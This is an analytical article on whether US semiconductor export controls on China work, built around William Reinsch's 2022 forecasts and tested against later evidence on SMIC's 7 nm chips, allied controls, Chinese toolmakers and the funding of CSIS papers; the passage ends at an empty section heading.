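# William Reinsch on whether US chip export controls on China work

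## The October 2022 controls and what Reinsch predicted

An export control is a rule that forbids companies from sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, moved to cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. People have argued since then over whether the controls work. William Reinsch, who ran the bureau under an earlier name in the 1990s, wrote predictions in late 2022 that were specific enough to check.

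Reinsch worked as a US congressional staffer for 20 years, mostly for Senators John Heinz and John D. Rockefeller IV. He was President Clinton's under secretary of commerce for export administration from 1994 to 2001. According to his CSIS biography, *William Alan Reinsch*, he then spent 15 years leading the National Foreign Trade Council, which represents multinational companies, and sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission from 2001 to 2016. He later worked at a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), where he held the Scholl Chair, a post devoted to international business. He retired in March 2026 but still writes his column.

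Reinsch's view carries weight because he administered export controls as under secretary. He testified before Congress 54 times in that role, by his own count in the 2021 column *Export Control Policy Rears Its Ugly Head Once Again*. He also helped create the policy that the 2022 rule ended, so he is partly judging his own work. The companies he later represented have an interest in selling abroad, though he made much the same case for exports while in office.

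### The policy he helped create

Reinsch and his CSIS colleague Emily Benson described the old policy most clearly in *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* (2023), an article for the Hinrich Foundation. For nearly 30 years, the United States tried to keep its adversaries, chiefly China, one or two generations behind in technology. As each new generation emerged, the government raised the threshold for controls and allowed older products to be exported. China went without the best technology, American companies spent their earnings from older products on research, and Chinese buyers had less reason to develop substitutes.

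The line had to move for computers because they were getting faster so quickly. Reinsch (1998) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* that in 1993 the government controlled any machine capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second as a supercomputer. Five years later, the average desktop PC was faster. Manufacturers had by then sold millions of machines with up to about twice that speed, and he thought it was futile to require licenses for such common goods.

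The other half of the argument was economic. The Pentagon depended on commercial computers but bought too few to keep their makers financially healthy, and more than half of those companies' sales were exports. In *Export Controls and Policy*, Reinsch (2000) summarized this as "exports = healthy high-tech companies = strong defense". A year earlier, in *Keynote Address*, Reinsch (1999) had predicted that if America stopped selling to China, competitors from Taiwan, Korea, Japan and Europe would take the business in less than a year.

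Reinsch often compares competition with China to a marathon, as he did in his early 2022 column *Running Faster and Tripping China*. The only ways to win are to run faster or to trip the other runner. Export controls are a way of tripping China, while research funding and subsidies for chip factories help the United States run faster. Reinsch accepts that some tripping is necessary, but he has thought since the 1990s that running faster matters more. He also often describes a fine line between under-controlling, which lets the adversary have things it should not have, and over-controlling, which takes revenue from American industry and gives foreigners a reason to build alternatives.

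Just after Reinsch left office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined how well the old policy had met its own goal. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) described an undocumented practice of keeping China at least two generations, or three to four years, behind the state of the art in chipmaking. Its source was a 1 March 2001 interview with the under secretary for export administration, the post Reinsch left that month. The Commerce, Defense and State departments denied that this was policy, although Commerce's written comments described something very like it.

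GAO found that China's best factories were already one generation behind or less, compared with seven to ten years behind in 1986. Foreign chipmakers had built much of this capacity, through joint ventures or plants of their own. Washington denied only 0.4 percent, by value, of the chipmaking equipment that came up for licensing between fiscal years 1997 and 2000. When it did refuse a sale, Chinese buyers could turn to suppliers in other countries. In 1998 it stopped the New Jersey firm Emcore from selling a machine to a Chinese research institute, and the German firm Aixtron sold the institute an equivalent one. Reinsch's later statement that the policy was effective because it kept China behind therefore needs qualifying, since China was already closer behind in chipmaking than the practice intended before he left office.

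### Why it had "run out of gas"

Reinsch began to ask in 2021 whether the approach had "run out of gas", and by October 2022 he thought it probably had. Its third benefit had faded, because selling older products no longer did much to discourage China from developing its own technology. Xi Jinping had chosen to develop it independently, and worsening relations and repeated American sanctions had sped up that effort. Reinsch's second reason was China's doctrine of civil-military fusion, under which the state may call on civilian companies to support the armed forces. The old licensing system depended on telling civilian buyers from military ones, and he thought there were no longer any reliable civilian buyers.

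Even so, he did not advocate broad controls. In the 2021 column he said that re-controlling older chips would "only make things worse", and he preferred to restrict chipmaking technology rather than the chips themselves. A second CSIS column from 2021, *Properly Protecting U.S. Security*, opposed wider use of the foreign direct product rule, which requires a US licence for goods made abroad with American technology. He feared that foreign companies would move their research out of the rule's reach. The October 2022 controls relied heavily on the foreign direct product rule.

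### What the rule restricted

The official summary, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, covers both the purchase of advanced chips and the means of producing them. Exporters now needed a licence to send China high-performance computing chips, computers containing them, or items for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one for a range of chipmaking tools, for parts that would help China build such tools itself, and for anything going to a Chinese factory that made chips beyond set thresholds:

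- logic chips, which do the calculating, of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or newer, if they use non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of how tightly its features are packed) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case on multinationals' plants in China. American citizens and residents now needed a licence to support advanced chip production there, even if the tools they worked on were uncontrolled. The foreign direct product rule extended many of these limits to goods made in third countries. According to *A Seismic Shift*, a CSIS analysis that Reinsch did not write, the rule was also meant to keep American chip design software from Chinese designers of high-end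 chips.

Unlike the old limits, these thresholds were to stay fixed. In his second 2022 column, *Export Controls*, Reinsch estimated that the rule initially affected less than 1 percent of chips being sold. He expected the effect to become much larger within a few years. Exceptional chip performance becomes ordinary within a few years, just as a 1998 desktop could match a 1993 supercomputer. As each new generation of chips exceeds the thresholds, the share of American products that companies cannot freely sell to China keeps rising.

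Reinsch saw this mainly as a drawback, but it was close to what the Biden administration intended. Three weeks before the rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, rejected the old "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said of advanced logic and memory chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS officials tied the rule to that sentence at a public briefing on 13 October, as the law firm Arnold & Porter reported in *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). A fixed limit widens the lead as American technology advances, provided that China cannot get past the limit on its own.

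Sullivan also pointed to the sanctions on Russia as evidence that controls could harm adversaries and, over time, "degrade their battlefield capabilities". BIS justified the controls by saying that China used such chips in weapons, military planning and the surveillance of its citizens. By these standards, the controls would work if China's access to advanced computing shrank relative to America's and its armed forces were weaker as a result. The administration did not promise that China would stop trying to make its own chips, or that American firms would lose nothing. It also planned to speed up American progress through the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden had signed that August and which put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research.

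Reinsch used a stricter test. In his first column on the rule, *Export Control*, he asked whether the benefit of denying China these technologies exceeded the cost to American industry and the added push to Chinese development. For example, if China fell further behind for some years but American toolmakers permanently lost their largest foreign customers, the controls could pass Sullivan's test and fail Reinsch's.

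### The forecast

The second column, written nearly two months after the rule, contains most of what can be checked. Reinsch called the rule "a gamble". He expected it to achieve its objective in the short run, but thought it "could well" leave America weaker in the long run. He said the answer would be visible "in a few years". He organised the long-run risks as four questions and answered each as far as he could:

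1. Would US companies lose revenue, and invest less as a result? They would lose revenue, and he put the loss at $4–6 billion, mostly in manufacturing equipment. The effect on investment was harder to predict.
2. Would China speed up its own technology? "Yes, certainly", although Beijing had made the basic decision years before.
3. Would third countries design out American technology, replacing it in their products so as to escape future controls? The rule gave them an incentive to, and it had happened before with commercial communications satellites.
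4. Would third countries try to compete in the field themselves? The temptation was there, but the cost and difficulty of entering the industry made new competitors unlikely at first.

The revenue figure is the most exact of these, though Reinsch gave neither a period nor a method for it. In the Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), Ansgar Baums, a critic of the controls, cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group of $1.4–5.2 billion a year in lost sales for American toolmakers. Reinsch's range is at the high end of Rhodium's, but it also includes some chip sales, so the two are not strictly comparable.

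His second answer is harder to refute than it looks. If China had already decided to pursue self-sufficiency, its progress after 2022 does not by itself show that the rule caused any of it. That would require evidence that progress came faster than it would have without the rule, and the same test applies to the later record of Chinese toolmakers.

Reinsch took part in the satellite dispute he cites as a precedent. In 2000, as under secretary, he told exporters that Congress's decision to move satellite licensing to the State Department had been a disaster for the industry. He and Benson later wrote that the American share of the world market fell from 75 to 25 percent in a few years. But chips are a harder case for his argument, as he concedes in his fourth answer. In 2023 he and Benson knew of no country that could make chips or chipmaking equipment entirely without US technology. They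 added that in this industry the short run lasts only a few years.

Other sceptics gave timeframes. *A Seismic Shift* quotes Tudor Brown, a former director of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, who thought the controls would slow China "for two to five years, not 10". In 2021 Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines (which print chip patterns), had said that under export controls China would be able to do everything itself in 15 years. Reinsch never said when his long run would begin, and he said only "could well", so his prediction is hard to prove wrong.

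The two columns are also in some tension. In the first, Reinsch expected the administration to answer its critics by calling the controls airtight, and he replied that "there is always leakage", meaning that some controlled goods reach their target despite the rules. In the second, he reported that most close observers thought the rule "relatively airtight" and likely to deny China the AI and supercomputing capabilities that worried Washington. That was other people's opinion, but his own forecast of short-run success seems to rest on it. The two views are compatible if the leaks are too small or too slow to matter for a few years. He did not say how much leakage would be too much, and the chip in Huawei's 2023 phone and later smuggling cases have made that question pressing. In his 2026 column *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he wrote that leakage did little harm when America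 had no hostile near-competitor, but that it can do a great deal now.

### Why the allies mattered

Reinsch thought the outcome depended on Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Their companies made advanced chips or the equipment for them, and if their governments did not adopt similar controls, China could buy from them what American firms could no longer sell. The United States would then lose market share to foreign rivals without cutting off China's supply. Emcore's lost sale in 1998 had been a small example of this. Reinsch was surprised that the administration had not secured the allies' agreement before it acted, and he took the lack of any agreement two months later as a sign of trouble.

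Officials admitted in briefings that unilateral controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". According to *A Seismic Shift*, the argument for going first was that long negotiations would have given China time to prepare and to divide the allies, and that America should act while it still had the advantage. Alan Estevez, the under secretary then in charge of BIS, expected an agreement with the allies before anyone could develop foreign equivalents of the American technology.

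Japan and the Netherlands did act the following year. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of advanced chipmaking tools on 23 July 2023. The requirement covers every destination, with a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. The Netherlands began to require licences for certain advanced tools on 1 September 2023. In *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the Dutch government gave national security as its reason and called the measure "country-neutral".

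Reinsch had guessed that the allies would "cooperate tacitly", without the open agreement that Washington wanted. He was roughly right about how they would cooperate, since both governments presented their rules as national measures and applied them to all destinations. But he underestimated how much they would do, because the rules were published legal requirements and came within eleven months of the American rule. South Korea and Taiwan had not joined by July 2023, when he and Benson described both as under increasing pressure to do so.

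## The Huawei phone of 2023 and what SMIC's chip showed

On 29 August 2023, three days before the Dutch licence requirement took effect, the Chinese company Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro smartphone. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China at the time. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyses chips by taking them apart, opened the phone and found a Kirin 9000S processor, which SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre (nm) process. The numbers in process names no longer measure anything on the chip, but smaller numbers mean newer generations. The October 2022 rule had set its limit for logic chips at 16 or 14 nm.

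Huawei was still recovering from earlier American controls. In 2019 the Trump administration put it on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies and people to whom exports need a licence. In 2020 further rules stopped TSMC, Taiwan's leading contract chipmaker, from manufacturing Huawei's designs. Gregory Allen writes in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023) that Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019 and at the start of 2023 hoped to sell 30 million. SMIC's chip allowed Huawei to sell 5G phones again.

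The Biden administration wanted to cut SMIC off from spare parts, servicing and advice until it had to fall back to older generations of chips. Allen argued that the rule had so far failed by that standard, because SMIC had moved forward. But SMIC had started from further ahead than many in Washington seem to have realised. It was selling 7 nm chips for bitcoin mining by July 2022 at the latest, three months before the rule. Those chips were easier to make than a phone processor because they lack the dense memory it needs.

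### How SMIC made the chip without EUV

Chipmakers print patterns onto silicon wafers with light, and the wavelength limits how fine the patterns can be. SMIC has deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. Only ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a machine can print in one exposure:

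smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of evenly spaced lines. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k1 stands for everything else that engineers do to sharpen the image, and 0.28 is close to the lowest value they can reach. The two kinds of machine then compare as follows:

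- DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 = about 40 nm
- EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 = about 11 nm

A DUV machine can therefore print lines about 80 nm apart, while the finest wires in SMIC's process for the Kirin 9000S are about 40 nm apart. Multi-patterning makes the finer spacing possible. In one version, the factory prints lines 80 nm apart, coats the sides of each line with a thin film, then removes the line. Each line leaves behind two strips of film, so the strips are 40 nm apart and serve as the stencil for etching. Repeating the process brings the spacing down to 20 nm. Another version splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, compares this to making a detailed picture by overlaying simple stencils.

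TSMC had already used this technique to mass-produce 7 nm chips by 2018, before it adopted EUV for the process. Its drawback is cost. In CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* (2023), Reinsch and the research intern Matthew Schleich estimated that SMIC might need to use the DUV machine three or four times on a single chip. Every extra round takes machine time, has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, and can introduce defects. A factory pays for each wafer whether or not the chips on it work, so halving the yield (the share of usable chips) doubles the cost of each good chip. Allen's industry sources put SMIC's yield at about 50 percent in 2023, compared with 76 percent for TSMC's early 7 nm production. Reinsch and Schleich thought SMIC's could be as low as 15 percent.

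### Reinsch's response

Members of Congress soon demanded new sanctions. Reinsch responded that September in his CSIS column, *Follow-Ups*. He wrote that new controls at this stage "would be based on ignorance", since there was still no definitive account of where the chip came from or whether SMIC could make it in large numbers. He argued that people who wanted tougher controls first had to establish who had broken which rule.

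Reinsch pointed out that export controls bind the exporter, and that the offence is exporting without a valid licence. The foreign buyer may be "the actual bad guy", but did not break the rule. SMIC appeared to have made the chip on "older, previously exported manufacturing equipment". Reinsch accepted that the facts might eventually show cheating, and that sanctions on the buyer might also be appropriate, but he wanted evidence first.

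Reinsch thought it would be "hubris" for Americans to assume that Chinese engineers could never match their own, or to attribute every Chinese breakthrough to cheating. He also saw the phone as a reminder of his and others' October 2022 warning that controls would accelerate China's effort to build its own chip technology. In the same column, he put off judging whether the policy was wise or would succeed.

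The first lesson holds up fairly well. According to Allen, SMIC already had nearly all the equipment it needed from its 14 nm production, and in 2021 it mainly lacked experience running a harder process. But industry officials told him that Huawei had most likely designed the chip with pirated American software.

The phone is weak evidence for the second lesson. SMIC had been working on this version of its 7 nm process since at least early 2020, and the phone went on sale less than eleven months after the October rule, so that rule can hardly have led to the chip. The 2020 controls are a more likely cause, because they pushed Huawei's orders from TSMC to SMIC. This would support Reinsch's general view that controls encourage substitutes, but not his use of the phone to confirm the 2022 warning.

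### Whether anyone broke the rules

Unlike Reinsch, who suspected an unlicensed exporter, Representative Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, suspected SMIC itself. *All Eyes on Phones*, in the trade newsletter WTTL, reported his statement that SMIC probably could not have made the chip without American technology and so "may have violated" the foreign direct product rule. He wanted to end all American technology exports to Huawei and SMIC.

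The version of the rule that applies to Huawei dates from 2020. It requires a US licence to supply Huawei with chips made using American technology, even if the factory is in China and regardless of when it bought its machines. Allen thought SMIC did seem to have broken this rule, because no 7 nm factory runs without controlled American technology. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), he called SMIC's 7 nm production on American equipment "already illegal".

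This rule weakens Reinsch's legal argument, and his column does not discuss it. Under the rule, SMIC is itself the supplier that needs a licence, so it could be in breach even if every machine had reached it lawfully. But in practice, Washington has little direct power over a factory in Shanghai. It can cut off future tools, parts and services, which again means regulating exporters.

Much of the evidence supports Reinsch's guess that SMIC had obtained its machines lawfully. When the Trump administration put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it told officials to deny licences by default only for items "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nm or below. Very few tools fit that description, since a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment when it moves to the next generation of chips. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Commerce approved 188 licences, worth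 nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers. Allen's sources said that after August 2021 the department refused nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants.

Chinese chipmakers also stocked up on tools before new restrictions took effect. China's imports of chipmaking tools rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, just before the Japanese and Dutch rules began. Most of these imports came from Japan and the Netherlands. The consultancy SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC was ordering tools for 28 nm production, which the rules allowed, and using them for 7 nm. Allen's sources disagreed about this, and he found no proof either way.

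One clear violation did come to light later. In February 2026 BIS (2026) announced a penalty of about $252 million against the American toolmaker Applied Materials for illegal exports to China. The law firm Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) identifies the buyer as SMIC and counts 56 shipments worth about $126 million. Evertiq's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (2026) adds that the goods were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, and that the company sent them through its Korean subsidiary. The last shipment was in July 2022. The American company had committed the kind of offence Reinsch had described, exporting without a licence. The settlement does not show whether SMIC used these machines for the Kirin 9000S.

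SMIC also got equipment from other Chinese factories. Allen's sources said that two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American tools after telling the sellers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm and had no ties to Huawei. They had too few customers to use all of the equipment, and in early 2025 they completed a sale of stockpiled machines to SMIC's most advanced plant, which also received tools from a Huawei factory. BIS had put both companies on the Entity List in 2024, but the machines were already in China by then. Harithas and Schumacher describe an overhead track that carried wafers between one of SMIC's advanced factories and an older one next door, so that the two worked as a single plant. Arrangements like these make it hard to enforce rules that depend on where in China a machine will be used.

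### From phone chips to AI chips

Reinsch had left open whether SMIC could scale up production. On 19 September 2023, Raimondo said there was "no evidence" that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. Two weeks later, she told a Senate committee that the reports about the phone were "incredibly disturbing" and that she needed "different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim, 2023, *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*).

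Reinsch and Schleich largely shared her first assessment. They expected 7 nm production on DUV machines to be "unprofitable and unsustainable in the long term", and they thought the lack of EUV put "a hard stop" on anything smaller. They judged the controls more favourably than Reinsch did in his own column that month.

SMIC has made the main processors for Huawei's flagship phones since 2023, which shows that it can sustain production for phones. It is harder to establish whether SMIC does so profitably, but losses need not stop it. China's government could afford to pay for the entire output of a plant making 35,000 7 nm wafers a month, which Allen calculated would cost $4.2 billion a year at the prices Apple once paid TSMC.

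AI chips are much harder to make than phone chips because they are so large. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield = e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The Ascend 910B die, the piece of silicon that does the computing in Huawei's AI chips, measures about 6.66 square centimetres. Allen put SMIC's yield for this die at about 20 percent in early 2025, which implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, a phone processor of 1.4 square centimetres would have a yield of about 71 percent. Allen reported yields of 50 to 70 percent for SMIC's phone chips, so a factory can have an adequate yield for phone chips even when its yield for AI chips is poor.

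The difference is even larger when measured in finished products. At a 50 percent yield, a wafer with room for 550 phone processors gives 275 good ones. The same wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, of which 16 work fully. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two dies, so those 16 make eight chips. About a quarter of these fail when the dies and memory are packaged together, which leaves six. The Mate 60 Pro proved that SMIC could make complex 7 nm circuits, but it was little evidence of how many AI chips China could produce.

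Estimates of the yield on AI chips vary. The *Financial Times* reported about 40 percent in February 2025, but Allen's sources disputed that figure, and he suggested that it might include partly defective chips. The bank Mizuho estimated about 30 percent that year, according to Wccftech. Tom's Hardware reported that four out of five chips made for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, missed their targets. For comparison, about 41.5 percent of the AI chips that TSMC made for the American designer Nvidia on its 7 nm process in 2020 were free of defects.

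Huawei has since changed its designs. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 4 square centimetres each, probably to improve yield. At SMIC's early 2025 defect rate, the simple model gives a yield of 38 percent for a die of that size.

### Later generations and output

SMIC's process has also improved. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a third generation of SMIC's 7 nm technology, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. In June 2026, a more detailed teardown by SemiAnalysis's laboratory, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), measured wires only 32.5 nm apart. One round of doubling gets a DUV machine to about 40 nm, so SMIC appears to double twice for this layer. N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly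 more than TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV. But N+3 takes more steps and costs more, and the phone chip performs like those in Android flagships from three years earlier.

So far, the "hard stop" has held in a narrow sense. TechInsights found that N+3 was still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, and TSMC was already making 5 nm chips for Huawei in 2020. But cost and difficulty limit SMIC more than physics does. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that SMIC's next process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm if SMIC used double doubling on more layers, though it would probably take longer to develop and leave less room for error.

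SMIC's wafer output is harder to establish. In early 2025 Allen put its 7 nm output at about 20,000 wafers a month. SMIC had enough DUV machines to make far more, but it was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. That shortage is some of the best evidence that the tool controls slowed SMIC. The transferred machines eased the shortage, and SMIC aimed to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis estimated its capacity for 7 nm and below at 45,000 by then, rising to 60,000 in 2026. But according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), Nikkei's sources put output for the whole country at fewer than 20,000 in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The difference between installed capacity and actual output may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

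SMIC is also no longer the only Chinese producer of 7 nm chips. Reuters reported that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, could make them and would reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. STEEL Team and colleagues say that SMIC is licensing its process to Hua Hong on the government's instructions. Sanctions on SMIC alone will be less effective if other factories can use its process.

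Demand for SMIC's 7 nm capacity still exceeds supply, and fifteen Chinese chip designers were competing for it in July 2026, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). Huawei has priority for much of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, but that these will provide less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia ships. Epoch says Huawei's tightest constraint is now the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need but the Kirin phone processors do not.

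People who consider the controls more effective than Reinsch does compare this output with what SMIC might have achieved without them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Nobody can test that directly, but SMIC's low yields and dependence on multi-patterning make a large effect plausible. Much of that effect would come from the Dutch decision on EUV, which preceded the October 2022 rule by three years and covered a machine that China could not buy from anyone else.

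## China replaces American tools and turns down American chips, 2024 to 2026

Two years after the October 2022 rule, Reinsch revisited his questions about it in his CSIS column *Designing Out U.S. Technology* and thought he could begin to answer two of them. American chipmakers had lost little revenue and toolmakers had lost more, and he expected the losses to grow as more chips exceeded the fixed limits. The controls had not changed China's policy of developing its own technology, but they had "no doubt accelerated" its efforts. He could not yet say whether China and other countries would remove American technology from their products.

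Reinsch also reported an "emerging consensus" that the controls had held China back in the short term, as he had forecast. He thought that over the long term, which he again put at only a few years, the cost to American industry might harm US security more than the controls helped it. The column gave no figures. The evidence was to come from four CSIS papers he was writing with junior colleagues, under the shared title *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*.

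### Design-out and design-around

The papers distinguish two Chinese responses. Design-out means replacing an American product with a comparable one from China or a third country. Design-around means developing a different technology that makes the controlled product unnecessary.

Chipmaking tools are the clearest case of design-out. Deposition machines lay thin films on a wafer, and etching machines carve the printed pattern into them. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research are among the leaders in both. Their main Chinese challengers are Naura and AMEC. In the series' paper on tools, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024) cite a press report that AMEC had 24 percent of sales of one type of etching machine in October 2022 and expected to reach 60 percent, while Lam's sales in mainland China fell sharply.

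Third countries gain too. An investor in YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, said the company uses Chinese equipment where it can, looks for a seller outside the United States where it can't, and develops the machine with a supplier if that fails. Japan's exports of chipmaking tools to China reached $3.32 billion in the first quarter of 2024, up 82 percent from a year earlier.

The main example of design-around is advanced packaging, which links several chips so closely that they work almost as one. A designer can combine weaker chips, called chiplets, to approach the performance of a single advanced chip. One method, hybrid bonding, stacks chips and joins them through closely spaced copper pads, so data travels only a short distance. Packaging machines work to tolerances about a thousand times coarser than those of chip fabrication, and many companies make them, including Chinese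 ones. Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch (2024) therefore advise against new controls in this field, where China already does 38 percent of the world's work by value.

The paper's examples show what Chinese engineers can do, but not that the 2022 rule prompted their work. YMTC used hybrid bonding in 2022 to make a 232-layer memory chip, well past the rule's limit of 128, and Huawei filed a patent on stacked chips in 2019. The paper acknowledges that China saw packaging as an opportunity before October 2022, and that few chiplet designs had become physical products. The public chiplet programmes it cites total about $20 million, compared with $1.6 billion for an American packaging research programme.

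Huawei has since put the idea of combining weaker chips into volume production with its two-die Ascend 910C. This makes up for the chips' weaker performance, but SMIC's low yields still limit output. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Huawei is also working on a stacked design called LogicFolding, which the company says will match TSMC's 1.4 nm chips by 2031.

The third paper, by Reinsch and Junusova (2025), covers chip design software. The dominant suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, a US-based subsidiary of the German company Siemens. By one estimate, their combined share of the Chinese market fell from 90 percent in 2021 to about 80 percent in 2023, though other figures in the paper are closer to 70 percent. The largest Chinese supplier, Empyrean, had 6 percent in 2024. Chinese companies spend about $270 million a year on research, out of $4.6 billion worldwide.

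Design software is hard to replace because designing a chip takes more than 40 steps, and the software has to fit the production process of the factory that will make the chip. Factories update the files needed for this about once a month. Experts cited in the paper doubt that China will have leading tools within the next decade. Reinsch and Junusova conclude that in chip design, the shortage of engineers and weak enforcement are more prevalent threats to the United States than design-out. This paper gives the series' main argument less support than the other two do. The fourth paper, on the components of chipmaking tools, does not seem to have appeared by December 2026.

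### Who paid for the papers

Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, an American maker of inspection tools, funded the first two papers. They also funded the third, together with SEMI ESDA, a trade group for the chip-design industry. The tools paper recommends that Washington limit further unilateral controls on tool sales, which would directly benefit Applied Materials. Some of its evidence comes from unnamed American toolmakers, and readers cannot tell whether the sponsors were among them. Reinsch's 2024 column presents the packaging paper's findings without mentioning who paid for it.

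The sponsorship is a reason to give more weight to the papers' public data than to what toolmakers told the authors in private. It does not show that the sponsors influenced the conclusions. Reinsch had made the same case since the 1990s, and the software paper's ranking of the threats does little to help companies that want fewer controls.

The tools paper does acknowledge that some controls work. It describes EUV lithography as a choke point and "a prime example of the power of export controls", because China can neither buy the machines elsewhere nor develop them quickly. The paper's sponsors do not make EUV machines, so this concession does not hurt their business. It still illustrates the useful principle that a control is more valuable when the buyer has no other source.

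### From lost sales to a narrower lead

In his 2026 CSIS column, Reinsch wrote that for American technology companies China is "simultaneously their best customer and their biggest threat". His economic argument against broad controls is that they reduce American companies' sales, so the companies spend less on research and lose the lead that the controls were meant to protect.

For the first step, the tools paper relies on an April 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The study found that after new export controls, affected American companies' revenue fell 8.6 percent and their share prices fell 2.5 percent more than expected. Asia Society's *Rethinking the small yard high fence* calls it one of the few independent studies of the subject.

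Yet the major Western toolmakers' sales to China boomed. In the first quarter of 2024, China provided 45 percent of their revenue, nearly double its share a year earlier. Reinsch and colleagues attribute this to stockpiling and a surge in factory building, and argue that American companies were getting a shrinking share of a growing market. That is consistent with one estimate that Chinese toolmakers' share of the domestic market rose from 21 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2023, which means the foreign share fell from 79 to 60 percent. Foreign companies would still have sold more in total if the market grew by more than about a third (79 / 60 = 1.32).

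The tools paper's figures end in early 2024, when Chinese factories were still stockpiling. But in October 2025 Reinsch and Junusova still put China's share of American toolmakers' sales at 40 percent. Three years of controls had not closed the Chinese market to the toolmakers, though they lost growth they might otherwise have had. They told CSIS that this loss was significant, but the paper gives no figure for it and recommends that the Commerce Department survey the industry. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a separate paper, says the debate too often proceeds "without any grounding in real-world data".

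There is less evidence for the second step. Reinsch and Junusova put research spending by chip fabrication and equipment companies at roughly 10 percent of revenue. At that rate, the $4–6 billion loss that Reinsch predicted in 2022 would mean $400–600 million less research. But none of the papers shows that an American toolmaker has cut its research budget, and a company whose sales are still growing has little reason to do so.

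Chinese toolmakers can catch up even if American research never falls, because sales to new customers at home fund their own research. The evidence for this third step is better than for the second. Revenue at China's ten largest toolmakers rose by 39 percent in the first half of 2023. Over the whole year, revenue rose by 32 percent at AMEC and about 50 percent at Naura. Between January and August 2023, local manufacturers won 47 percent of Chinese foundries' tenders for machinery.

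Chinese toolmakers started from very little, since China accounted for only 3 percent of the value added in the world's tool industry in 2022, compared with America's 47 percent. They have also made less progress in advanced tools than these growth rates suggest. The tools paper lists deposition, etching and process control (which includes inspection) among the areas where controls have trouble creating choke points. But SMIC's advanced factories were short of American tools of these kinds in early 2025, so Naura and AMEC could not yet fully replace them.

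### Whether Beijing would have done it anyway

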